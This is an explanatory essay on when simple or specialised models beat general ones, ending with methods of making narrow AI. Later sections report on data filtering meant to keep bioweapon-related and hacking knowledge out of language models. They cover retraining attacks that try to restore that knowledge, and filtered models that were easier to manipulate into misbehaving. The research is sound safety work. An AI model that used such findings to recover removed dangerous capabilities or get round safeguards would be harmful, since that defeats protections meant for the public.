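An investor with N funds can put 1/N of the money into each. The standard alternative is mean–variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It sets the weights to give the best trade-off between expected return and risk, and it would be the better method if the investor knew the true returns and risks. In practice, the investor has to estimate an average return and a variance for every fund, and a covariance for every pair. That means 350 estimates for 25 funds (25 + 25 + 300) and 1,325 for 50.

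In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the equal-weight rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models included corrections meant to limit estimation error. Each month, the researchers estimated each model's parameters from a window of past returns, usually the previous 120 months, and used them to choose a portfolio for the following month. They judged the results mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return in excess of a safe investment's return, divided by the volatility.

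None of the 14 portfolio models consistently beat equal weights. For portfolios of US stock market sectors, plain mean–variance optimisation had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to fit it, but only 0.08 on new data. Equal weights had a ratio of 0.19.

Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that the plain optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data (roughly 250 years) for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (roughly 500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal weights. Nobody has records that long, and data from centuries ago would reveal little about today's companies.

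The best-known reply, *In Defense of Optimization* by Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), argues that the optimisers did badly because they took expected returns from the last five or ten years, which no sensible investor would do. When Kritzman, Page and Turkington used a much longer history, or did not predict differences in return and only minimised risk, optimised portfolios generally beat equal weights. This seems right, within limits, because average returns are much harder to estimate than risks, so not estimating them removes a large source of variance.

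Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, mixed the equal-weight portfolio with an optimised one. The mixtures usually beat either portfolio alone, for the same reason that a prior of intermediate strength beat both tallying and regression in Parpart and colleagues' simulations.

The choice of assets also helped the equal-weight rule. Most of the datasets consisted of whole industries, countries or other large groups of shares. These groups are already diversified, so poor weights do limited harm. The harm from equal weighting could be greater with individual shares.

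### Life outcomes: 160 teams and four variables

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Salganik and colleagues (2020) used its data to run a prediction contest, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

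The teams saw the true outcomes for half of the families and used them to build their models. The organisers kept back the rest, and scored the entries by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than giving every family the average scores 0.

The 160 teams that submitted valid entries included many that used modern machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers compared the entries with a regression on just four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark. Different methods also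 tended to predict poorly for the same families, which suggests that the errors came mostly from the data or the outcomes themselves.

The contest's 4,242 families are very few for learning which of 12,942 variables matter, so its results don't show that four variables contain nearly everything worth knowing about a child's prospects. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They found some events that happened after the data collection and could hardly have been foreseen, along with influences that the survey had never measured.

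More data can improve predictions of some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a network on Danish registers covering about six million people, and it predicted early death clearly better than the simpler models they tried. Because the outcome and country were different, this result doesn't show that a larger Fragile Families study would have predicted grit or eviction better.

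### Tables of data: the case where pretraining wins

Hospitals, banks and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each fact. A typical task is to predict one column, such as whether a borrower will default, from the others. For years the usual method was boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether the borrower's income is above a certain level. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each built to correct the errors left by the ones before it.

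Boosted trees contain thousands of fitted numbers, so they are not simple procedures. But the engineer fits them from scratch to one table, so comparing another model with them can show whether training on other tables helps.

Deep networks long failed to beat tree-based models on tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared the two on 45 datasets with about 10,000 rows each, and the trees did better even after extensive tuning of the networks. The paper attributed this partly to the networks' preference for smooth patterns, when real tables often contain sudden jumps, and partly to irrelevant columns, which hurt the networks' performance. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2023) responded with a test on 176 datasets. On many, the difference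 was negligible or smaller than the gain from lightly tuning the trees.

The networks in those contests also started from scratch on each table. TabPFN does not. Its developers, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it as follows:

1. Generate an artificial table from a random set of cause-and-effect relationships.
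2. Show the network some complete rows, and ask it to fill in the missing column in the others.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its errors, and repeat with a new table, about 130 million times in total.

An analyst gives the finished network a real table, and it predicts the missing values without further training. In effect, the artificial tables give it a prior about what relationships in tables tend to look like, which lowers its variance on small samples.

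Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled accuracy so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst scored 0. Without tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.94 on classification tasks, and CatBoost, the strongest version of boosted trees, averaged 0.75. With tuning, the scores were 0.95 and 0.82. TabPFN did as well with half the rows as CatBoost did with all of them.

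Erickson and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop TabPFN, then included it in TabArena, their 2025 benchmark of 51 datasets selected from more than 1,000. They found that pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets. Boosted trees were still strong, but ordinary deep networks had caught up with them when several were combined and given enough computing time.

The pretrained models have since improved on larger tables too. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows, and on TabArena it beat tuned boosted trees by a wide margin. It matched AutoGluon, which spends four hours tuning and combining many models. In February 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that TabICLv2, another pretrained model, did even better without any tuning and could handle tables of up to a million rows.

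Simple models used to have their clearest advantage on small datasets. On this evidence, broadly pretrained models have removed much of that advantage, but some may remain on very small datasets. These benchmarks mostly use tables with at least several hundred rows, whereas tallying did best in the heuristics contests when there were only a handful of examples.

This result doesn't favour general systems over narrow ones either, because TabPFN is itself narrow. It can work with medical, financial or scientific tables, but it only fills in a column. It can't write a phishing email or book a flight. Engineers can therefore give a system broad experience of one kind of task without giving it a broad range of abilities. How language models compare with specialised systems is a separate question.

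### Winning, tying and failing together

People often cite results like these as if they all showed that simple models are good enough. A comparison between two models can't show that by itself, because it leaves out how much of the outcome anyone could predict. One way to include it is to calculate

share of possible improvement = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − unavoidable error)

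Cole and colleagues' figure of 77% is a measure of this kind. The baseline is a prediction that uses no information about the case, such as the average.

Suppose the baseline error is 10 and the unavoidable error is 2:

| Finding | Simple model's error | Complex model's error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple beats complex | 4 | 6 | 75% and 50% |
| Simple ties with complex | 4 | 4 | 75% each |
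| Nothing predicts well | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6% each |

When a simple model wins a comparison, it has been shown to be better only than the models it was tested against. ARGO outperformed the recency rule, and optimised portfolios outperformed equal weights once Kritzman and colleagues stopped using recent returns as inputs. Someone whose simple rule has beaten one complex model should therefore test it against a better-regularised one before concluding that the rule is the best choice.

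When a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one, there is a stronger reason to choose the simple model, which is cheaper to run and easier to check, if both are highly accurate. If both are inaccurate, their similar performance is no reason to use either. For example, if a city wanted to offer help to the families most likely to face eviction, the four-variable regression would do almost as well as the best of 160 entries, but both would miss most of the families who needed help.

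The unavoidable error is the hardest part to estimate. Biologists can estimate it by repeating an experiment and measuring how much the results differ. Researchers cannot repeat a childhood, so an R² of 0.2 might be close to the limit or far below it.

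## Specialised and general AI systems on the same tasks

TabPFN was trained on a wide range of tables but can perform only one task with them. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were trained on text about almost every subject, and since 2023 they have overtaken purpose-built systems in several fields. In other fields, purpose-built systems still perform the task, sometimes with a language model giving them instructions.

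### Finance and mathematics

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg published details of its own language model. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model had 50 billion parameters and learned from 569 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly half of them from financial documents. Bloomberg compared it with three openly available general models. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recounts that Bloomberg's model was much better than the others at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. All four models were close at picking out names, and BLOOM, a general model more than three times the size of Bloomberg's, came first.

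OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, its specialised financial model. BloombergGPT had outperformed the general models Bloomberg tested it against, but these did not include GPT-4. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared the two on questions that require calculations from company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%, although BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying names. The comparison can't isolate the effect of specialising because GPT-4 was almost certainly a much larger model.

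The pattern was similar in mathematics, where the systems are easier to compare because they were tested on the same kind of exam. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers used a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. AlphaGeometry 2 learned from artificial geometry problems. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean. One solution took three days, whereas students get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

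A year later, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limit. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. General models have also moved beyond school competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

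Specialised training still played a part in this. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 Gemini model a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints for Olympiad problems. AlphaProof would have had far fewer practice problems without a general model to translate them. Each kind of system depended partly on the other, so the results don't simply show that general systems beat specialised ones.

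### Medicine: two studies, opposite winners

Doctors can ask clinical questions of a general AI assistant or a specialised one, such as OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature with references. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared it with general models and came to opposite conclusions.

The first study, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, found that general models were better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical assistant. They used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, then added 100 based on physicians' real queries after peer reviewers raised concerns about the benchmarks. Three physicians from a panel of 12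 scored each answer to the added questions without knowing which system had written it.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on medical licensing questions, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on the real queries.

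*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties and judged which was better. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both at about −2, and GPT-5.5 was at −21. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

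| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | a ChatGPT service for organisations | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians grading | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Grading method | score each answer separately | choose between two answers |
| Winner | general models | OpenEvidence |

Each system won on questions that came from its own kind of product. Doctors may well send different questions to each kind. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre and uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each study sampled mainly from the questions they send to one kind of product.

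This can't be the whole explanation, because both groups also used questions from HealthBench and still disagreed. The NYU researchers had three AI models grade those answers, and peer reviewers worried that such judges would favour general models. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was biased towards its own answers. But the AI judges in their study generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so biased judges are probably not enough to explain the disagreement either. The two groups also tested different versions of most of the systems, and scoring an answer against a rubric may reward different qualities from choosing between two answers.

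Both studies have attracted suspicion. OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann disputes. OpenEvidence ran the survey for the second study and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, the second study's authors had no affiliation with the company, and OpenEvidence also came out ahead among physicians who did not use it.

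Medical training gave models no consistent advantage in smaller comparisons. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B was the only medical model that regularly came near the top, and the others did no better than several general models. Adding medical software around a general model may not help much either. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents used more than ten times as many tokens as the plain models but were only modestly more accurate.

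A well-made clinical product still seems able to compete with general models on the questions its users ask. But newer general models have replaced the ones tested in both June studies, and neither study measured whether patients did better.

### Proteins, weather and chess

Specialised systems have a stronger case when the task involves something other than ordinary language. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures. It also compares each new protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because positions in the chain that tend to change together as proteins evolve probably touch in the folded protein. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about proteins, but that text contains little of this information.

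Weather forecasting has the same problem on a larger scale. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), by Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast represents the world as about a million grid points and tracks 227 quantities at each, so each snapshot contains about 235 million numbers. Few of the facts in a language model's training text would help it calculate the next snapshot. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

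Broader training can help here too, if the data are relevant. Cristian Bodnar and colleagues presented Microsoft's Aurora model in *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025). Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and tropical storm paths. Aurora covers more tasks than GraphCast, but all of them concern the atmosphere and oceans.

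In chess, the specialist's main advantage is speed. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search through possible moves with a small neural network trained on positions that earlier engines had scored. The network is small enough for Stockfish to examine millions of positions a second. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general language models held by Google's Kaggle platform. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, typical of a casual club player. Engines have ratings above 3,500. Newer language models may play far better, but a model that takes seconds to choose a move still can't search the way Stockfish does.

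A language model that can run software can use a specialist system instead of solving a problem itself. It can enter a chess position into Stockfish and copy out the answer, and it can use AlphaFold or GraphCast in the same way. A test that allows this measures the language model and the specialist together. The pair should be about as accurate as the specialist alone, except when the language model makes a mistake in entering the problem or reporting the result, and it is often easier to use.

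This arrangement supports the competence claim for narrow systems, because it works only if somebody has built a good specialised system, but it does not support the safety claim, because the language model keeps all its other abilities.

### Robots

Until recently, specialised systems also seemed securely ahead in robot control. Dedicated control models learn mainly from recordings of robots in action and convert camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In July 2026 Anthropic found that general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

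General models have improved quickly since then. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that after five attempts the model painted an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis then gave general models control of a simulated humanoid robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

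Success varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. None of the models finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

General models have also overtaken dedicated ones in one ranking. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and language models hold the top two places. However, they are slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task.

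Playground investigated why the leading models had improved so fast. Language models control robots by writing code, so their robotics scores normally rise with their coding ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which on this index makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times higher than predicted. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the general models won partly because they had received specialist training, as Gemini had in mathematics.

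Dedicated models still have the more impressive result from a working factory. Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's robotics models had succeeded 96% of the time on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot had to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the work and another moved the arms and hands. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

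The 96% and the 61 out of 100 can't be compared directly, because the first is for a single job in a real factory and the second is for ten simulated jobs in unfamiliar rooms. A fair comparison would give both systems the same brackets and the same amount of time.

Specialised and general systems can also work together. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) summarises a test in which GPT-6 Astra worked with π0.5, a dedicated control model. The pair succeeded 48% of the time on part of the RoboDojo benchmark.

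### Small models for agents' routine work

Even where a general model is more accurate, much of its ability may go unused. Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, argue this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a language model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one person to use. In 2025 that meant fewer than about ten billion parameters.

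An agent turns one job into many separate requests to a language model. Most of these are repetitive, such as choosing the right piece of software, extracting a date from an email or filling in a form in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are already good enough for most such requests, easier to adapt and much cheaper. They estimate that a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

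They suggest that companies switch gradually:

1. Record the requests that an existing agent sends to its large model.
2. Remove private information.
3. Group the requests into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task and train it on the recorded examples.
5. Send those tasks to the small models, and repeat as new data come in.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the requests these agents send to large models. They based the estimates on which requests looked simple enough, and did not test them by replacing the large models and counting the errors. They acknowledge two objections: that larger models will always understand language better, and that large data centres may be able to run big models very cheaply because they serve so many customers at once. It is unclear which conclusion would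 benefit Belcak's employer, Nvidia, since it sells chips for both data centres and personal computers.

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise recommends using small models by default and large ones only for complicated reasoning, safety-critical judgements and very long documents.

Independent measurements support part of the argument, but they mostly cover single requests rather than whole jobs. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues trained a program to send easy questions to a cheaper model, Mixtral, and hard ones to GPT-4. The combination kept 95% of GPT-4's performance and cut costs by 85% on open-ended conversation, but by only 45% on exam questions and 35% on school mathematics. Mixtral is well above Belcak and colleagues' size limit.

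A much smaller model can do well if its task is narrow enough. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It was more accurate than both a medical language model and a general model 70 times its size. The researchers point out that the comparison was uneven because neither of the other models had been trained on the hospital's data. But a hospital choosing a system would want to use its data, so the advantage is real.

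Whether switching saves money depends on what happens when the small model gets something wrong. Suppose it costs c per request, the large model costs C, and the small model succeeds with probability p. If a free check catches every failure and passes it to the large model, the average cost is

c + (1 − p)C

This is less than C whenever p is greater than c/C. If the small model costs a twentieth as much as the large one, it saves money when it succeeds more than 5% of the time.

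Without such a check, errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and each must be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of jobs (0.99²⁰), while one that gets 97% right completes only 54%. This two-point difference would look trivial in a test of single requests. Small models are therefore safest where software can check the answer, for example by confirming that a form is complete or that a program runs.

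An agent that keeps a large model in reserve is still a general system. It may use its broad abilities less often, but it can still use them for anything the small models fail to handle.

### What broad training adds

General models do well on many specialised tasks because of transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another. For example, a model that has learned to follow an argument in legal documents needs fewer examples to learn to do the same in medical documents.

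The arithmetic of bias and variance shows when this helps. Suppose a specialist trained from scratch has no bias and a variance of 100/n, where n is the number of examples from its niche. A general model that has seen none of those examples relies on related tasks, which leaves it with a squared error of 4. A third option is to adapt the general model to the niche by averaging the two predictions, with the best possible weight on each. Writing S for the specialist's error and G for the general model's, the error of that average is

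S × G ÷ (S + G)

| Examples from the niche | Specialist from scratch | General model | Adapted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.098 |

Borrowing from other tasks removes most of the specialist's error with ten examples but makes almost no difference with 1,000. If the other tasks had less in common with the niche, the general model's error would be larger, and borrowing would stop helping much at a smaller number of examples. If the general model's squared error were 100, borrowing would reduce the specialist's error only from 10 to 9.1, even with ten examples.

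This model is deliberately simple, and in practice nobody knows the best weight in advance. Adapting a model badly can also make it worse. The HIV comparison lists two ways medical training might do this. The medical texts may be too narrow to cover how people really talk, and the model may lose some of what it learned in earlier training.

Still, the arithmetic fits the comparisons fairly well. A clinical question may concern a rare disease with few recorded cases, but it has many links to the rest of medicine and to ordinary language, so general models do well. Weather forecasters have decades of global measurements in a format very unlike text. Stockfish can draw on billions of scored positions, and training it on unrelated subjects such as history would not improve its evaluations.

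The model leaves out speed and cost, which can make one system the better choice even when two are equally accurate. A self-driving car such as Waymo's can't wait 30 minutes for an answer. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the medical model MedGemma did better than much larger general models on some tasks with medical images. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive rival. For a clinic that reads thousands of scans, a specialised model might be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate.

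However, MedGemma is an adapted general model that became better at medicine without becoming narrow. Its developers found that it did only slightly worse on general tests than the model they started from.

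## Ways to make a narrow system, and how narrow it comes out

MedGemma's developers wanted a better medical model and had no particular reason to remove its other abilities. A developer who does want a narrow system can build one that never acquires the unwanted abilities, or take a general model and try to remove or block them.

| Method | Starting point | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
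| Training from scratch | an untrained network | trains it only on examples from the niche |
| Pruning | a general model | removes parts of it, then retrains the rest on the niche |
| Distillation | a general model and a smaller untrained one | trains the small model to imitate the general one's outputs in the niche |
| Data filtering | an untrained network and a broad dataset | deletes the unwanted material and trains on the rest |
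| Unlearning | a general model | trains it to fail at a chosen subject |
| Topic restriction | a general model | makes it refuse requests outside the niche |
| Fine-tuning | a general model | trains it further on examples from the niche |

The amount of unwanted capability left at the end varies a lot, and for some of these methods hardly anybody has measured it.

### Training from scratch

The surest way to keep an ability out of a network is to train the network only on data that doesn't teach that ability. Stockfish's network was trained only on chess positions, so there is no need to test whether it can write phishing emails. But a network may fail to learn some narrow skills from examples of those skills alone.

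In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task based on parity, whether a group of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s. The first few digits are switches, each standing for a fixed group of positions in the rest of the string. The network has to give the parity of all the digits whose switches are on, without being told which positions belong to which switch.

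A small version might have two switches and four other digits. Switch A stands for the first two digits and switch B for the last two. If the digits are 1101, the answers are:

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | even |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | odd |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | odd |

The last row is a composite task. A network that has learned the A and B tasks can solve it by combining their answers, because an even number plus an odd number is odd.

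The real experiment used four switches and 64 other digits. Each switch stood for four positions, so the composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16. When the training data contained equal shares of the four component tasks and the composite task, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and the successful ones typically needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

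Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, since the missing digit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four, so learning the component tasks replaces one very large problem with four much smaller ones. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and more reliably (27 successes against 19). This fits the explanation, because the second layer can combine the answers that the first computes.

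Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad range of text. AlphaFold and GraphCast also became very good by training on data from their own fields.

The networks in the experiment needed training on the component tasks, but not on unrelated material. A developer who knew which simpler skills a job depended on could perhaps train a model on only those. Michaud and colleagues had a list of the component tasks because they had invented the overall task. Nobody has such a list for writing good software, and a complete one might include much of what general models learn.

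### Pruning and distillation

Training a network broadly and then cutting it down would avoid the need for a list. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, because a developer could keep the neurons for the wanted skill and delete the others.

Michaud and colleagues pruned their networks by switching off each neuron in turn and measuring how much the error on the wanted task changed. They removed the neurons that made the least difference, then retrained the rest on that task. They first tried this on parity networks that had learned two separate composite tasks, aiming to keep only one. Even after pruning as heavily as they could while preserving the wanted task, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill. The amount varied with the random seed used to train the network.

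Pruning worked better when they first continued training on the wanted task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights, which pushes all the weights of a little-used neuron to zero together. They could then remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch on more natural tasks. In one, a general network had learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the narrow task was to recognise only even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning reached that threshold with fewer neurons and fewer training examples than the other methods. Only pruning consistently did so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

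The other task was predicting the next token in files of Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model predicted Python much more accurately than a model trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama model. The researchers call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model. The pruned model also had an advantage, since Meta had already trained it on a huge amount of text. So pruning seems to require the least additional training for a developer who already has a general model, but this doesn't show that it is the best method overall.

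After moderate retraining, Llama models pruned at random predicted Python as accurately as models that had lost the parts judged least important for it. The Python skill was apparently spread throughout the network, and retraining repaired the damage. If pruning cannot separate the parts that matter for Python from those that don't, there is little reason to expect it to make a model safer by removing an ability such as writing phishing emails.

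Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the pruned digit and language models outside their narrow tasks, so nobody knows whether pruning removed those models' other skills. Their only direct evidence that pruning does this comes from the small parity networks. A pruned model has fewer parameters and probably can't hold as much, but a small model can still be general.

Distillation may leave less unwanted capability behind, because the student model starts untrained and learns only from outputs the developer selects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which distilling on filtered data robustly suppressed a capability. But the students had at most 500 million parameters, and the attempts to restore the capability lasted no more than 500 training steps.

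How far either method can go depends on what general models have learned. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy the few that a niche needs into a small network. If its ability comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model that performs as well may be much harder to make.

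### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether they could keep knowledge of a single subject out of a model, even when someone later tried to add it. The subject was biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Resistance to later training matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify their parameters. The researchers tested the model with fairly harmless questions about topics such as virology and laboratory techniques, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

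Their filter worked as follows:

1. Use a language model to extract a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. Search every training document for those terms, and keep any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.
3. Have a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, judge the rest and remove those that are really about the subject.

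A stricter version skipped the third step and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was more than 8% of the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. On a version of the test that prevented the models from comparing the possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

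The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. They trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number for a serious attacker. They think finding good training material could be the bigger obstacle, since the research datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

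The filtered models could still answer well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This is a clear weakness, because a filtered model connected to a search engine might be able to use information it had never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model and keeps the parameters private could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when the model is working for trusted users. This resembles Drexler's plan to give each copy of a compact learner the knowledge of only one field.

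Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Two other studies removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because knowledge and tendencies are learned differently. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them, but a model doesn't need rare facts to be insulting.

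These models were small and performed well below the best open models of their size, and a multiple-choice biology test is very different from a test of whether someone could build a weapon. But the evidence that unwanted knowledge stayed out is much stronger here than for pruning. The result is still a general system with one subject missing. To fit it to a niche, a developer would have to identify and remove every other dangerous subject that the niche did not require.

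### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot also trained a version that kept the material, to measure the effect of removing it.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw so that it could run any code it liked. The targets included the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

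| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

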